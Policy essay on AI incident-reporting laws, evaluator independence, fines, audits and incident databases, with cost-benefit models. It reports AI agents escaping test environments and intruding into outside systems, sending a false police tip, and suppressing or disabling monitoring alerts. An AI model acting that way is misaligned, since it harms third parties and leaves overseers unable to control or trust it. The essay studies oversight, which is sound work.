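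On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. They wrote that AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, that the two shouldn't have other significant business together, and that payment shouldn't depend on the findings (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture has trouble meeting the condition about other business, because it and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

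Even a fixed fee can discourage a harsh report if the evaluator hopes for another contract. Suppose the evaluator would earn $10 million from that contract, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by ten percentage points. Reporting honestly then costs the evaluator $1 million on average, while nearly all the benefit goes to people who will never pay it anything. The evaluator also has a reason to protect its reputation, since a company that wants to reassure the public gains little from an evaluator nobody believes. But the public can judge that reputation only if it eventually learns what the evaluator missed or left out.

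METR avoids this conflict by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also depends on the companies for access, which a developer could end in response to a harsh report.

Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. A pool would make it harder for one developer to punish an evaluator, but it would give each developer a reason to let the others pay. Suppose six developers each gain 33 cents in public trust for every dollar that any of them contributes. Each dollar is then worth about two dollars to the group but only 33 cents to the company that pays it. On commercial grounds alone, no developer would contribute unless its payment secured payments from the others.

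## What changes when the law requires incidents to be reported?

A law can stop people from waiting for each other to report an incident by naming who must report it. The laws described below require an AI company to report a serious incident caused by its model, even if someone else has already reported it.

Adding a fine to the waiting rule shows the effect. Let v be what a party gains from a report, c what reporting costs it, and q the chance that somebody else will report anyway. Let F be the fine for silence and a the chance that the authorities discover it. Reporting is worth v − c, and silence is worth q × v − a × F, so reporting pays if

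(1 − q) × v + a × F > c

Without a fine, the left side falls to zero as q approaches 1, which is why people wait. With a fine, a × F remains even if somebody else is certain to report. Suppose that admitting to an incident costs a developer $400,000 in lost sales, the fine is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 50%. The expected fine for staying silent is then $500,000, so the developer does better to report, regardless of what it expects others to do.

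A legal duty to report works best when it falls on one party. Most of the drug-induced kidney injuries in the two French studies went unreported despite such a duty, but it falls on health professionals in general. Each can leave the form to a colleague, and if nobody files it, officials can't easily tell who is at fault. With an AI model, it is usually clear which company developed it.

A company's employees can still wait for each other to speak up. Suppose ten of them know about an incident their employer hasn't reported. Each would benefit if it were reported, but speaking up would bring her a loss half as large as that benefit. By Diekmann's formula, the chance that all ten stay silent is 46%. If legal protection against retaliation reduces the loss to a tenth of the benefit, the chance falls to 8%.

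Reporting laws put the duty on developers, since a legislature is unlikely to fine a million chatbot users for failing to report a minor flaw. These laws cover what developers tell the state, but not what users tell developers. If users don't report a problem and the developer doesn't notice it, the developer has nothing to report.

### Four duties to report

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's is the RAISE Act, and the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

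| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | The same | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Critical safety incidents, with California's definition of catastrophic risk |
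| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by member states | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can the public report? | Not under this article | Not under this article | Yes | Yes |
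| Applies from | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The New York deadline and penalties come from Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a law firm's summary of the law before its March amendment. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, the RAISE Act requires all frontier developers to report, but the state can enforce certain duties only against large ones. Similarly, SB 53 requires developers with revenue of $500 million or less to report incidents, but its fines don't apply to them.

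Article 73 requires providers to report an incident before anyone has finished verifying it. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, an official copy of the amended text, a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

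For medical devices and some other systems already covered by an equivalent reporting law, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. This spares companies from reporting an injury twice, but it also means no single authority receives every report of an injury involving AI.

California and New York both accept reports from the public. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists what New York's form must include: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. California's SB 53 requires the same four items. Such a form takes far less work than the 53-field one Longpre and colleagues found, though a user would have to understand the legal definition to explain why her case qualifies. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may"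 review the public's.

SB 53 also requires every frontier developer to publish, before or when it releases a new model, a way for people to contact it. The law doesn't require the developer to reply.

### What applies in December 2026

Only Article 55 and SB 53 have practical effect so far. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force in July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 therefore binds hardly anyone yet. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

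California seems to have published no count of the incident reports it has received. The state's public list of reports that agencies owe the legislature has an entry titled *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The entry gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and showed nothing filed as of August 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that leads to the reporting portal, gives no number either.

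The first report will contain only anonymised totals, and individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If the totals are zero, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, the definition excluded what did happen, or developers failed to notice or report it.

Secrecy also limits how much a report helps other developers. Officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 doesn't mention sending it to other AI companies whose models may share the flaw. Companies can warn each other voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an arrangement for sharing vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but says it is unclear how this works in practice. The same review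 found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

### How much a fine can achieve

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's sales for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million. If admitting to an incident would cost that developer $10 million, the fine wouldn't make reporting worthwhile even if the state were certain to find out. Concealment could involve more than one violation, since SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would take ten maximum fines to equal the loss.

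Article 55 allows much larger fines. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, so it should admit to the same $10 million incident if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 3.3%. Both calculations assume the maximum fine, which a first offender may not receive. They also leave out the lawsuits and reputational damage that could follow if a concealed incident came to light. These may deter concealment more than California's fine does.

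A reporting duty that binds every developer can also make it less risky to admit an incident. If one company admits to an incident while its rivals conceal theirs, customers may switch to the rivals. Customers have less reason to switch when every company has to report. This may be one reason a developer would ask for regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026. OpenAI had just had an incident of its own to explain, so it may also have wanted to reassure the public.

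### Harms too small to report

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
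- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping substantially with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

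The five-cent flaw costs a million users $50,000 in total. It would need 20 billion users, more than twice the world's population, to cause $1 billion of damage, and even then it would count only if it involved one of those three kinds of conduct. The program that garbled doctors' notes about pregnancy complications might injure several patients over a year without causing a critical safety incident. The EU's definition is wider and includes serious harm to one person's health, but a wrong answer that wastes an hour of someone's time isn't reportable anywhere.

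These exclusions matter because the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty partly as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns, and such patterns often consist of events that look minor individually. The authority would learn of the pregnancy flaw early only if some of the errors had already caused serious harm and somebody had connected that harm to the program.

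Lowering the threshold to cover every failure could produce more reports than officials can review. If each case took two hours, one type of failure that occurred a thousand times a day would occupy 250 officials working eight-hour days. Developers could instead report serious incidents individually and send monthly totals for the rest, sorted by type of failure and type of user. A rule like the European one for drug companies could also require developers to pass on users' complaints.

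California is considering a wider definition of reportable incidents, mainly to cover loss of control. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published in November, would also shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). They focus on catastrophic risk and leave out harms such as discrimination and damage to children's mental health. They need the legislature's approval to become law.

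### The advantage of not knowing

California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, says that the state's law, SB 53, doesn't define "discover" and advises companies to define it themselves. In the EU, the reporting period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system "becomes aware" of the incident. In New York, according to Fisher Phillips, it starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred.

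When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose an alarm sounds on day 0, staff strongly suspect a serious incident on day 5, and they confirm it on day 20. A 72-hour deadline that starts at confirmation ends on day 23, while a 15-day deadline that starts at strong suspicion ends on day 20. A company can also postpone confirmation, and therefore the first deadline, by investigating slowly.

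A developer that never looks for incidents faces even less risk of a fine. An earlier example showed that a promise to publish everything can discourage a developer from testing for a flaw. A reporting duty can likewise discourage it from looking for incidents. Raising the fine for failing to report doesn't help, because a company that doesn't know about an incident hasn't broken the rule.

Consider an incident that has already happened. Let B be what the developer would gain by discovering it early, after paying for the monitoring, and D what disclosure would cost. If the developer doesn't look, outsiders expose the incident with probability r, and the company then loses D plus an extra amount X for having missed it. Looking is worth B − D, assuming that the company obeys the law once it knows. Not looking is worth −r × (D + X). The developer should therefore look if

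B + r × X > (1 − r) × D

Suppose B is $2 million, D is $10 million and X is $5 million. If the chance that outsiders expose the incident, r, is 30%, the left side is $3.5 million and the right side is $7 million, so the developer does better by not looking. It looks only when r is above 53%. The fine for failing to report isn't in the formula.

Developers therefore have the most reason to watch for harm to people who would notice it themselves. A technology company with its own security team may well detect an intrusion, so r is high. A small clinic or an individual may never find out, so the developer has less reason to check for harm to them. This is a prediction based on incentives, and no study appears to have measured whether reporting duties reduce monitoring at AI companies. The example may also understate developers' other reasons to monitor, such as keeping their own systems safe.

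### Three intrusions in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face noticed first and announced that it had detected an intrusion, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). That announcement came on 16 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI announced the incident the next day, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

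A shorter deadline would have made no difference here. Counting from 20 July, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day limit on 4 August, and OpenAI went public before both dates. The delay happened because OpenAI didn't notice the problem sooner. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping the test environment, but the court hasn't ruled on these claims. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

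SB 53 didn't cover the intrusion, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called that gap a mistake. The closest category is for deceptive models, but OpenAI would have owed the state a report under it only after concluding that its agents had deceived it and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The caption of California's complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

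Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face intrusion reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. Incidents involving unreleased models could be hard to cover, since the Act's duties mostly concern products on the European market. One of the two models involved in the intrusion was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

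The victim in the second case waited much longer to be told. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later, an interval that AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a commentator's newsletter, also reports. California's 15-day limit would have started only when OpenAI discovered the intrusion, so it isn't comparable with the 84 days. Without the discovery date, we can't tell whether OpenAI was slow mostly to notice the intrusion or mostly to report it.

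Canberra also wouldn't have learned of the incident through SB 53. The law requires a developer to tell California's emergency office, or another suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger, but it imposes no general duty to tell the victim.

In the third case, Google confirmed in September that its model Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. The public learned of this about four months after it happened, though Google may have told the companies sooner.

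A less serious incident at Anthropic involved a delay in noticing and a separate delay in reporting. According to AI Central, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July, where it landed in the spam filter. Anthropic discovered this at least about two months later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The nine-day delay would satisfy a 15-day reporting rule but not a 72-hour one. Neither rule would have shortened the time Anthropic took to notice.

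In all of these cases a developer's own agents or models affected outsiders, and none involved an ordinary user who noticed a flaw and said nothing. The cases can therefore show whether developers notice and disclose incidents, but not whether users leave reporting to each other. They are also a biased sample of developers' behaviour, because the list can't include incidents that companies have kept secret, so typical delays may be longer than these.

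There could be many undisclosed incidents. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Most of the incidents may have been trivial. A wider reporting duty would let officials judge that without having to issue subpoenas and then sue.

### Making developers look

If developers don't know about incidents, the law can require them to monitor their systems and let outsiders check that they do. In the example with a 30% chance of exposure, an expected penalty of $4 million for failing to monitor would raise the left side from $3.5 million to $7.5 million, so the developer would monitor.

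SB 53 partly addresses this. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they identify critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But each company writes its own framework, so a company that promises little monitoring can easily follow it.

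An earlier version of the bill would have made developers hire independent auditors every year from 2030. The legislature dropped this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. Companies with revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance, and violations cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on 1 January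 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the example above, even if a $1 million fine were certain, it wouldn't be enough to make the developer look.

An auditor can read a random sample of a company's records to find incidents the company missed. Suppose a developer ran 100,000 agent tests in a year and lost control in 80 of them. An auditor who examined 1,000 tests would have a 55% chance of seeing at least one loss of control, and one who examined 5,000 would have a 98% chance. A compliance audit may not include this kind of search, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without looking for incidents those procedures missed.

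The records may also be incomplete. According to the Associated Press, California's lawsuit notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor who relies on the same monitoring would also miss any events that went unrecorded as a result.

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when developers choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR, which has embedded evaluators at Anthropic, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The November recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licences of any that lacked independence or expertise.

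Under the same recommendations, auditors would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators would then see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published report, though the public might not.

One recommendation could work against the others. It would fund a public computing centre through a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors. The surcharge would give developers a reason to buy less auditing, unless the law fixed the amount.

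California has passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems' safety, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The governor has told agencies to put both into effect faster than planned.

### What incident databases can count

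While the official reports remain confidential, most public information about AI incidents comes from databases that draw largely on the news. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, lets anyone submit a published report of an incident. Editors check the submission and group reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that automatically searches news articles and sorts them into incidents. The EU wants its reporting rules to fit with international efforts such as the OECD's, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

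These databases avoid some of the obstacles to reporting. Nobody has to persuade the developer to answer, and a journalist may already have checked the facts. One well-documented case can show other developers that a failure is possible. But the number of cases depends on journalists' interest as well as on what AI systems do:

cases in the database = incidents × share that reach the news × share that the database picks up

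Suppose 10,000 incidents occur in one year and 1% of them reach a database. The next year only 8,000 occur, but public concern has grown and 2% reach it. The number of recorded cases rises from 100 to 160 even though incidents fell by a fifth. AI Central compares coverage of AI incidents to coverage of plane crashes, in which rare, dramatic events dominate and normal operation isn't news. News articles also seldom say how often people used the systems, which makes it hard to calculate an incident rate from them.

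Combining two databases doesn't solve this. If one lists 400 incidents, the other lists 300 and 200 appear in both, capture-recapture gives a total of 600. That is at best an estimate of how many incidents reached the news, because an incident that no journalist heard about couldn't have appeared on either list. Developers' reports to the state could supply a list from a different source, but California will publish only anonymised totals, so outsiders won't be able to tell which reported incidents the databases already contain.
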